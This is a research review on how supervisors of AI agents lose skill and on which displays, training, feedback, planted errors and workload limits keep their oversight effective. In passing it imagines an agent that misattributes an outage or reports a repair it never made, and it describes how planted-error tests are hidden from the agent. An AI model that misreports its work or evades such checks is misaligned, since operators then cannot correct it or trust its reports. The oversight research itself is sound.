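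### The accountants who had forgotten how

The longest case comes from an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, its accountants used specialised software to track clients' fixed assets, such as machinery, and how much value these lost each year. The job is tricky because the figures in a company's accounts can differ from those in its tax return. If nobody reconciles the two, the difference grows for years and becomes very hard to trace.

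The firm then replaced the software with a less automated system to simplify its IT. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues happened to be interviewing staff about automation at the time, as they report in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). Three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do the work themselves. They had to relearn it on the job, which was slow. One said that with automation, people don't "contemplate the deep origin of things".

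An accountant whose skills have declined may still produce correct figures for years, because the software produces them. The accountants had no reason to test what they could do alone before they lost the software, so losing it was, in effect, their first test.

The study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, three of them from outside the firm. Nobody measured the accountants' skills before or after, so the evidence depends on what people remembered and were willing to admit. The researchers also studied only one firm in depth, because they had found a problem there. The case shows that a company can lose a skill without noticing, but not how often this happens.

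### Learning with an AI assistant

Randomised trials are easier to run on learning a skill than on losing one, because everyone starts without the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All used Python at least weekly, and none knew Trio. Half could use an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the others had only documentation and web search. Everyone completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz.

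According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, the AI group scored around 50 percent on the quiz and the other group about 65 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. Engineer's Codex, a newsletter, puts the score gap at 0.74 standard deviations. If scores were roughly normal, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen person from the AI group about 70 percent of the time. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which matters for supervision because much of an agent operator's work is finding faults in code they didn't write.

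InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. This suggests that how people use the assistant matters a great deal, but the evidence is much weaker than the comparison between the randomised groups, because participants chose how to use it and those who ask why something works may learn more anyway.

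The trial covered one short session with a quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks of using the library. The assistant was a chatbot that answered questions, and someone who hands a whole task to an agent might learn even less.

High-school students show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand of them, in which access to GPT-4 raised scores on maths practice problems by 48 percent. On a later exam without it, the students who had used it scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had it, though their practice scores alone would have led a teacher to think they were learning faster.

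AI can also build skills when people do the work themselves. In another trial in the same paper, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. The AI's role was nearly the reverse of an agent's, which does the work and leaves the person to evaluate it.

There is little evidence from longer periods. Riedl and Bogert tracked how chess players used AI feedback over time. According to de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to engage with it. This finding has the same weakness as the one about conceptual questions in the programming trial, because players who were keener to improve may have chosen better ways to use the feedback. The chess players also practised the skill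 themselves before asking for feedback, unlike an engineer who approves an agent's firewall rule without having written it.

### Why people may not notice their own decline

Operators who work with automation can lose skill without noticing, because they still do their jobs every day. Macnamara and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who uses an AI assistant and continues to operate successfully. The surgeon may take these results as proof of her own skill, without considering how the operations would have gone without the assistant. Learners have even less basis for judging their skill, because they have never done the task alone. A clear explanation from the AI can also make them feel that they understand the task better than they do.

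This theory is plausible, but when Macnamara and colleagues wrote it in 2024, they knew of no research that had tested how AI assistants affect users' skills. Some later evidence fits the theory. De Jong cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which language models improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their own accuracy.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, the small three-survey study at a German university campus, also compared participants' confidence with their accuracy. Over six months, the share who used AI daily rose from 52 to 96 percent. Participants were right 95 percent of the time on the simplest maths problem and 48 percent on the most complex. On the most complex problem, the share who believed they were right was 35 percentage points higher than the share who were, though fewer thought they could prove their answer.

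Accuracy fell from easier problems to harder ones, not from month to month, so these numbers don't show a decline in skill. The study had no comparison group without AI, and its participants changed between surveys. It asked only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem how confident they were, so the gap may partly come from comparing different groups. At most, the study suggests that people who use AI for hard problems often can't tell whether the answer is right.

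### An operator who cannot judge the output cannot calibrate her trust

To match her trust to the agent's reliability, the engineer has to be able to tell good work from bad. Suppose she judges each change by reading it. If the agent gets a share p of its changes wrong, and she suspects a share H of the bad ones and F of the good ones, the share that looks wrong to her is

p × H + (1 − p) × F

Now suppose an update raises the agent's error rate from 2 to 10 percent. How much of the difference she sees depends on her skill:

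| | H | F | Looks wrong before the update | Looks wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 84% | 16% | 17.4% | 22.8% |
| Out of practice | 50% | 16% | 16.7% | 19.4% |
| No ability left | 16% | 16% | 16.0% | 16.0% |

The difference she sees is the real difference multiplied by (H − F). With her skills intact, the 8-point deterioration looks like 5.4 points. Once she is out of practice, it looks like 2.7 points. The number of changes she must read grows with the inverse square of the difference she sees, so she now needs about four times as many to detect the deterioration as reliably. If she lost the skill entirely, reading more changes would not show her that the agent had become worse.

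An operator who no longer understands the network will still learn about some of the agent's errors when something breaks. Between outages, she has to rely on other signs, such as the agent's reputation, a tidy explanation, or servers that are still running. These tend to look good whether or not the agent's firewall rules are safe, so overtrust is probably the usual result. She could also undertrust the agent and reject a correct rule just because it looks unfamiliar.

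In Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' model, skill loss can reinforce itself. Relying on automation makes people complacent, so they pay less attention to what the system is doing, stop maintaining their own skills, and assess its output less carefully. As their skills erode, they depend on the system even more. The researchers compare this to drinking coffee to make up for poor sleep, which works in the short run but makes it easier to put off sleeping properly. The model is based on the interviews at one firm, so the strength of each link is unknown.

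An operator can also rely on the agent more without trusting it more. If the engineer can no longer write routing rules herself, refusing the agent's rule leaves her with none, so she may approve it despite serious doubts. A questionnaire might then show falling trust while the logs show that she approves everything. Planted errors would be more informative, because a fall in her d′, which measures how well she tells good changes from bad, would show her loss of skill even if she hadn't noticed it.

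### Which skills can an operator afford to lose?

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. Few drivers of automatic cars suffer from being unable to change gears by hand, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time away from learning a useful one. Macnamara and colleagues accept that people may not need to maintain a skill if AI becomes nearly perfect at the task in almost all circumstances. They expect medicine to continue needing human experts because new problems, such as unfamiliar viruses, keep appearing.

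Even the accounting firm may have gained more from the software than it lost. In a later article, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught the team off guard. If, for example, the software saved ten hours of work a week, it would have saved 3,640 hours over seven years. If five accountants then needed 100 hours each to relearn the job, the firm would still have saved 3,140 hours.

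But the firm chose when to switch the software off, and its accountants had time to relearn. A pilot with a faulty airspeed reading has to diagnose the fault within minutes. The harm from losing a skill therefore depends on how suddenly someone might need it, as well as how often.

People who work with agents also gain new skills. Anthropic's employees, for example, have learned to write reusable instructions and build dashboards. These skills help an engineer direct more work, but they don't help her judge whether a particular firewall rule is safe. In its account of the programming trial, Anthropic expects that people will still need the skills to catch errors and guide what AI produces.

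To supervise the server agent, the engineer needs to be able to work out what traffic a firewall rule lets in. She also needs to know which services depend on which, what a mistake would cost, and which test would expose it. She can forget the exact commands for renewing a certificate, because she can look them up and see at once whether they worked. The colleague who joined later has to learn how firewalls fail, but may never need to write rules quickly.

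To take over from the agent, the engineer has to find the fault without the agent's account of what happened, choose a repair, and carry it out under pressure. She also needs to know what state the servers are in. Bainbridge reported that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. After six months and about 5,000 changes by the agent, the engineer may need much longer, even if she remembers everything she knew about networks.

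Taking over from an agent is easier when the system can be stopped. Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. If the company can stop the agent, restore last week's configuration, and let customers wait an hour, the engineer has time to consult the manual. But if the agent manages a payment system that has to stay online, she needs to be able to repair the system while it is running.

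## Which information and training keep trust matched to reliability?

An engineer who can tell a good firewall rule from a bad one may still approve a bad rule from an agent because she expects the agent to be right. Her employer can try to correct that expectation by training her or giving her more information about the agent. Most tests of these measures lasted a single session and used AI systems that only give advice. Nobody seems to have studied any of these measures over months of work.

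### Lower trust or better judgement?

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes, 20 of them bad. The employer could add a banner to every prompt that warns of possible mistakes, or give the engineer a list of the agent's recent errors, sorted by type. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Bad changes stopped | Good changes stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 8 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 1.0 |
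| Warning banner | 12 of 20 | 215 of 980 | 1.0 |
| List of errors by type | 12 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 1.5 |

The banner and the list both raise the share of bad changes she catches from 40 to 60 percent. The banner makes her warier of every change, so she catches 4 more bad ones but also stops 117 more good ones. Only the list raises her d′, which measures how well she tells good changes from bad.

Lowering trust can still be worthwhile. At the earlier costs of $20,000 per miss and $100 per needless stop, the banner saves $80,000 in misses and adds $11,700 in needless stops. But if the operator already trusted the agent the right amount, a banner would only make her trust it too little.

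Some measures make people follow less of an AI's advice without helping them tell right advice from wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedged answers made people less likely to accept an AI's advice but no more accurate. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw an AI's confidence followed wrong advice less often than those who didn't, but they also rejected right advice more often.

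### Reliability and confidence displays

The simplest display shows how often the system is right. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested one with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either used the drone's automatic inspection or examined the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time until a thunderstorm cut its accuracy to 50 percent, and an on-screen indicator showed the drop.

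The 28 participants who got no further warning examined 15 percent of the pictures themselves before the storm and 22 percent during it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Across the experiment, people who examined pictures themselves during the storm were right 86 percent of the time, so these participants would have done much better without the drone. They may have needed longer to learn what the indicator meant, since the session lasted less than nine minutes. Constantly watching such information can also add to an operator's workload, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*.

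An overall accuracy figure doesn't help an operator choose which changes to check. Confidence scores for individual changes might, but only if they are lower for changes that are more likely to be wrong. If an agent is right 98 percent of the time and marks every change "98 percent confident," its scores are correct on average but don't show which changes to check. If it instead marks 900 routine changes 99 percent and 100 firewall rules 89 percent, matching the error rates in the earlier example, the engineer can read just the firewall rules, a tenth of the changes, and see 11 of the 20 errors.

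People respond to confidence labels even when the labels are unrelated to accuracy. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. The researchers labeled answers as high or low confidence regardless of whether they were right. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones at 3.62, a gap almost exactly as large as the one between their ratings of right and wrong answers. The study found no sign that the label had less effect when the answer was wrong.

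In interviews, people also disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One person assumed that a very confident system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. An engineer who thinks this way would check least when an agent was overconfident, which is when it would be most likely to mislead her.

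More detailed uncertainty scores have not made people's answers more accurate. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that answered four of them correctly. Some participants saw no uncertainty information. Others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word. Participants' accuracy was between 62 and 66 percent in every group, with no significant differences. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, 73 percent of the time compared with 67 percent for those who saw no uncertainty information.

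Showing participants a score for each reasoning step reduced web searches from 34 to 25 percent of questions. These participants searched on 34 percent of the questions the model got wrong and 16 percent of those it got right, while people without scores searched about equally often in both cases. The more selective searching didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because the questions were hard to settle even with a search engine.

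#### When the confidence is wrong

Language models are often overconfident, and people rarely notice a consistent bias. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time. The system's stated confidence averaged 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group. Only 26 percent of those with the overconfident system realised it was overconfident. Advice raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the stated confidence matched the system's accuracy, by 7 when it was too high, and by 6.5 when it was too low.

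In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the bias and gave them feedback on every practice question. About three quarters now recognised the problem. They followed less of the overconfident system's wrong advice, but also came to distrust its answers in general and rejected more of its good advice, so their results didn't improve significantly.

Correcting the scores would probably work better than warning people about them. If an audit finds that 90 percent of the changes marked "99 percent" are right, the display can show 90 percent instead.

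### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to give the operator reasons she can check, but it can also simply persuade her. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations can make people rely on AI too much. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a similar result by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations helped people accept right advice but did not help them reject wrong advice.

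Explanations sometimes don't change how confident people are in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' average confidence was 5.7 or 5.8 out of 7 whether they saw one of two kinds of explanation or none. Confidence was only slightly lower when the AI's advice was wrong.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the AI's output easier than doing the task. It also cites a study in which splitting a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions made the results easier to verify.

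An explanation of why a firewall rule follows good security practice therefore probably won't help the engineer, because she would have to analyse the rule herself to check the explanation. A list of the machines that gain access to the customer database would help more, because she could spot a wrong entry in seconds. It would help even more if a separate program produced it.

### Hearing about failures and seeing them

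A company can tell operators in advance what a system does badly. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in Britain, who judged 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer. Before they started, one group saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the system's answer a lot. This group's scores on a general trust questionnaire didn't differ significantly from the other groups' scores once the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as general willingness to trust AI. Its ratings of individual predictions differed from those of the group that got the least information, but not consistently.

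Which predictions people happened to see explained much more of the variation in how well their trust matched the system's accuracy, so Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than advance information. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, though. If everyone always answered "70 percent", people who saw predictions that were 70 percent accurate would be perfectly calibrated and people who saw predictions that were 90 percent accurate would be 20 points off, even though nobody had learned anything. Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because participants never found out which predictions were right.

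Better evidence that experience helps comes from training in which the system actually fails. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students and none for the others.

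In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid caught nine faults and then missed one. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80 percent missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures in practice. When the aid missed another fault, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in practice. Training that includes failures is therefore most valuable when the first real failure could do serious harm, such as an agent exposing a customer database.

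But what the students learned didn't carry over to other kinds of failure. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students made the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite arrangement, in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't make them watch more closely for faults the aid might overlook.

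This is a form of the functional specificity that Lee and See describe. One advantage is that a single bad experience didn't make students distrust everything the aid did. But it also means a company has to cover each kind of failure separately. Practice with bad firewall rules may not prepare the engineer for an agent that blames an outage on the wrong cause or reports a repair it never made.

A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so even though they had looked at all the readings that would have shown it was wrong. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The life-support experiment fits that conclusion for wrong advice, but training clearly reduced the number of students who overlooked the first silent failure.

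The study was small, and the students trained and took the test on the same day. Nobody knows whether the effect would last through six months of good results. A company would probably need to repeat the practice, since people forget weaknesses they don't encounter, as the drivers described earlier did.

### Feedback on outcomes

Operators can also learn from finding out which of the agent's actions were right. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot's answer was correct, the type of confidence or source label they had seen no longer affected their trust. Among participants who had seen a statement of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The drop was larger for those who had seen high confidence.

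This study used one answer per person, so it shows that outcomes matter more than labels but not that feedback produces calibrated trust. Better evidence for the effect of feedback comes from experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people learned to follow good language models and resist bad ones only when they saw the correct answers.

Feedback is harder to provide at work, because someone has to find out what the right answer was. Suppose an auditor examines 20 of the engineer's 200 changes each week and 1 percent of the agent's changes are wrong. The audit would find one error every five weeks on average. If ten engineers in similar jobs shared their audit results, each would see about two errors a week.

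How often the feedback arrives may matter too. A green tick after each of 200 changes could make the engineer more willing to approve bad ones, as constant feedback did in the image-search experiments. A weekly list of errors, grouped by type of change and showing the total number of changes of each type, would give her the error rates without the ticks. Nobody seems to have compared these two formats among operators of AI agents.

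An operator also needs to know how good her own judgement is. *Are You Really Sure?* found that people relied on AI wrongly more often when their confidence in their own answers didn't match their accuracy. A useful report on her past decisions would therefore include the good changes the agent proposed and she refused, as well as the bad ones she approved.

### Committing to an answer first

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by having them answer the question themselves first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most, and there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it.

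Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

People also abandon answers they have committed to. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors diagnosed each case alone before they saw an AI system's diagnosis. When the system's diagnosis was wrong and differed from theirs, they switched to it 26 percent of the time if they trusted the system highly and 8 percent of the time otherwise. The analysts in the farming study, who worked with a real agent, also often gave up a position when the agent disagreed.

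*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on plans like those agents present for approval. The 214 participants reviewed a language model's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

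Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed responses, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the group that considered changed steps, not with the group that answered no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend questions about assumptions, but their experiment doesn't show that these work better than asking no questions. Participants considered the questions about changed steps more helpful, so their opinions are a poor guide to which questions work better here.

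Forcing takes a lot of time for someone who supervises an agent. If the engineer has to write every firewall rule before she sees the agent's version, the agent saves her hardly any time. She could instead write down which traffic the rule should allow. At 30 seconds each, this would take 10 minutes a week for 20 firewall rules, and writing something similar for all 200 changes would take 100 minutes.

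### Warnings when trust seems too high

Some systems intervene only when a person seems to trust them too much. This was the main idea in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment. Some participants who kept choosing the automatic inspection during the storm got a warning in the form of a sign, a sound, a cartoon drone or a sentence.

The warning "This choice might not be a good idea" worked best. Participants who got it examined 63 percent of the pictures themselves during the storm, compared with 22 percent for those who got no warning. Together with the drone, they achieved a d′ of 0.92, compared with 0.38 without the warning. They were also right more often (72 versus 60 percent), although accuracy didn't differ significantly across the five groups.

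The warning seems to have helped by getting people to inspect the pictures themselves. If someone is right 86 percent of the time alone and the drone is right 50 percent of the time, examining 63 percent of the pictures by hand should give an accuracy of about 73 percent, close to the observed figure. Relying less on the drone was useful because it had become unreliable. But the weather never improved again, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have gone back to using the drone once it was reliable again.

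Such a warning also requires knowing that the person would do better than the system. The researchers knew this because they controlled the storm. If an agent can detect that its firewall rule is probably wrong, it can simply not propose the rule. The method is more practical when a company has an outside reason to doubt the agent, such as an audit that found many errors in one kind of task.

Srinivasan and Thomason used people's own trust ratings as the trigger. Participants rated their trust out of 10 after each of 30 problems. When it was above 8, the system added reasons why its next answer might be wrong, and when it was below 5, it added reasons why the answer might be right. In a test on science questions with a real language model, 30 people had this system and 30 had an unchanging one:

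| | Unchanging system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |

Overreliance and underreliance both became less common, and lowering trust alone could not have reduced both. In a related experiment, making people pause for ten seconds when their trust was high also reduced overreliance. Counterarguments helped less when people saw them every time. When the system was overconfident, people with high trust who saw counterarguments every time did worse than those who saw none.

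These sessions gave participants the correct answer after every problem, which an engineer rarely gets. She also wouldn't want to rate her trust 200 times a week. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from session records instead, but their best estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's ratings.

Over months, people may also learn to dismiss the warnings, as the Tesla drivers did. If the engineer can see why a warning appeared, she may take it seriously for longer. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, greater transparency seemed to reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which people start to reject a system after repeated false alarms.

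### Which measures are worth their cost?

This ranking orders measures by the strength of the evidence that they help people tell right output from wrong, strongest first. It involves some judgement because the experiments used different tasks and measured results differently.

| Measure | Evidence | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on outcomes | Fairly strong, including tests with language models | Minutes a week, if someone else does the audit |
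| Practice with failures | Large effect on one kind of failure, in a small study | Hours, with separate practice for each kind of failure |
| Warnings triggered by high trust | Promising, but the trigger is hard to build | Seconds per warning |
| Committing to an answer first | Mixed | Highest, because it recurs with every decision |
| Confidence scores | No gain in accuracy in the language-model test, and harmful when wrong | Seconds per change |
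| Explanations | Useful mainly when they make checking easy | Reading time for every change |
| Disclosure of limits | Small and inconsistent effects | Minutes, once |

Disclosure is still worth doing because it takes little effort, but a company shouldn't expect it to make operators check more. For the server engineer, I would start with a weekly list of audited errors and an afternoon of practice on the agent's past mistakes. She could then reserve the habit of committing to her own answer before seeing the agent's for firewall rules and database migrations. She may dislike that last step, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites initial evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

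This information can go out of date when the vendor replaces the agent's model, because the new model may have different weaknesses. The company therefore has to record which version made each error, and repeat the audit before telling the operator that an old warning no longer applies.

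## Which changes to the work keep human checking effective?

Information and training change what an operator knows about her agent. Her employer can also change the job itself: what appears in her queue, how long she works on it, and which decisions reach her. Much of the long-term evidence comes from airports, where staff must stay alert for bombs even though bombs are extremely rare.

### Planted errors in live work

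Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system tells her at once whether she has found a test image. If she has, she inspects the bag again without the added image, and if not, her colleagues search the bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that also appears when she misses a test image. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

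Airports project images of threats onto screeners' views of bags, both in the hope of keeping screeners ready to report real threats and to measure how many each screener catches. The evidence for the second use is stronger. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport where software projected threats onto 2.9 percent of bags. The 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million projected threats. Their scores on these predicted their performance in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. An earlier study had found a modest correlation (0.31) between projected-threat scores and covert-test results in one set of data and none in another.

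The scores need a lot of tests behind them. After about 100 projected threats per screener, roughly 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues cite advice that this share, r, should be at least 80 percent, and ideally over 90, before a score has consequences for an individual. With k times as many tests, it rises to

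kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

so 80 percent takes about 170 projected threats and 90 percent about 390. If the server engineer's team planted errors at the airport's rate, she would see about six a week among her 200 changes, and 390 would take more than a year. Her manager shouldn't discipline her over a few misses. European rules send a screener whose score is too low for more training, and she has to pass a test before she can screen bags again.

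It is less clear that projection helps people find real threats. The low-prevalence effect suggests that it should, but airports typically project threats onto only 1 to 4 percent of bags. That is still rare, since 2 percent counts as low in the experiments reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019). *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found that the frequency of threats in a simulated hour of screening changed how much evidence screeners wanted before reporting one. Planted errors therefore probably make people more willing to stop both harmful and harmless actions without making them better at telling the two apart, which may be enough for an operator who approves too easily.

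Projected threats also don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34 percent were rated unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and some lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. This affected 65 percent of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of the images of bags. Screeners at that airport caught 88 percent of projected threats, and the researchers think they would probably catch fewer real ones.

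#### Doing the same with an agent

A company with a server agent could copy most of this. Its software would occasionally show the engineer one of the agent's past mistakes in place of a real change. Whether she approved or stopped it, the software would discard it, tell her it was a test, and put the real change back in her queue. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used a similar swap, but nobody seems to have published results from months of planting errors in an agent's live work.

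At $5 a check, as in the earlier example, six planted errors a week would take $30 of the engineer's time. Her 200 real changes carry an expected loss of $4,000 a week, so the planted errors would cover that $30 if they raised her catch rate by one percentage point. Building a system that never lets a planted error through would cost much more than her time.

Someone may also take a planted error for a real one. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like an explosive. According to AviationPros, she pressed a button that should have identified the image as a test, but the system didn't respond. Staff then searched the bags on the conveyor belt by hand and couldn't find the device, according to Schneier's *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (2006). Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, and no planes left for more than an hour.

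An engineer who finds a planted rule that exposes the customer database might likewise shut the database down or start warning customers. The company needs a second way to identify a test in case the message fails, such as a list that the security team can check within a minute. It should also keep planted errors out of any files and logs the agent reads, because the agent might copy or try to repair them. An engineer who assumes a real error is probably another test does little harm if she always stops the change before considering whether it's a test.

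Poorly made planted rules would be a harder problem to notice than a false alarm. If they tend to name servers that don't exist, or lack the agent's usual explanation, the engineer may learn to recognise them and catch every one while missing the agent's real errors.

### Periods of manual work

An employer can also have the operator do the task by hand for a while. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people monitored automated engine gauges for three 30-minute sessions, in a flight simulation like the one from 1993 described earlier. During the first 40 minutes, every group missed most of the failures. One group then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. After the automation took over again, both groups caught significantly more of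 its failures than people whose engine task had stayed automated.

The experiment measured the benefit for 40 minutes at most, so nobody knows whether it would last a day or a week. It is also unclear whether people improved because they had practised the task or because the handover drew their attention back to the gauges. Given the second group's result, an employer may not have to interrupt everyone's work. But picking out the people who need interrupting requires a measure of how well they monitor, such as how many planted errors they catch.

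Aviation regulators recommend manual work for a different reason, to preserve skill. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, such as when their workload is low. The advice is sensible, but the 747 pilots described earlier had kept most of their hand-flying skill and were much worse at navigating and diagnosing faults. An engineer who spends an hour a week typing routine commands may also be practising the wrong skill.

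The operator would probably gain more from writing two of the week's twenty firewall rules herself, or from looking for the cause of an outage before she reads the agent's diagnosis. The two rules would take her 40 minutes a week, at 20 minutes each. Someone should pick the two at random, because people with a deadline tend to pick the easy ones.

### Limits on time and volume

European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images at a time, followed by a ten-minute break or a different task. The limit seems to come from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested it at an airport over four months in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023). They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes.

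In the long sessions, the share of projected threats that screeners caught stayed stable when the flow of bags was light or average. It fell only when the flow was heavy, because screeners sped up. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, they caught 94 percent of projected threats at first, 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30. Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider a session limit of 30 or 40 minutes. However, screeners in their study could stop whenever they felt tired, and the average session lasted only 35 minutes. The results for long sessions therefore come from people who felt able to continue, so they support letting people choose their breaks as much as they support longer sessions.

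Doctors who read mammograms mostly got better as a session went on, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024). One likely reason is that they can look at each image for as long as they need, as operators can with approval prompts. Employers should therefore probably worry more about operators having long queues of prompts than about them working long shifts.

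If a proper check of a firewall rule takes five minutes, an engineer with an hour for reviews can check twelve. When the agent writes twenty, the other eight have to wait, go to a colleague, or take effect unread. Without a limit, she is likely to spend only three minutes on each of the twenty. The company could instead decide which rules can skip review and have the agent pause when twelve are waiting.

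Two engineers could rotate between reviewing the agent and doing similar work by hand, so that both keep practising. Each would know less about what the agent did while she was working by hand, and nobody seems to have measured whether the practice makes up for that.

#### Monitoring attention

Some cars detect whether the driver is holding the wheel, and others track her eyes with a camera. Software for supervising agents could similarly track how long an operator looks at a change, whether she opens the relevant files, and whether she disagrees with the agent as often as she used to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, suggests watching for review times that shrink while approvals stay constant, or that don't grow as the agent's work gets more complex.

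The Tesla drivers described earlier learned to satisfy their car's reminders without watching the road more. Similarly, an operator who must keep every prompt open for ten seconds can read her email during that time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that people may game such measures, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. An employer could reduce both problems by looking only at figures for the whole team and using them to adjust the workload.

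### Fewer and better questions

The engineer has more time for each question if the agent asks fewer. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 changes were firewall rules, and these contained 11 of the 20 errors. If she reviews only the firewall rules, she can spend ten times as long on each, and the share of bad changes among those she reads rises from 2 to 11 percent. According to the research on rare targets, this higher share should also make her more willing to stop a bad change.

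She would no longer see the other nine errors, so the company has to choose what to leave out by how much harm an error could do and how easily someone could undo it, as well as by how often errors occur. For example:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | No review: memory settings on a test machine | Automatic check: deleting old log files |
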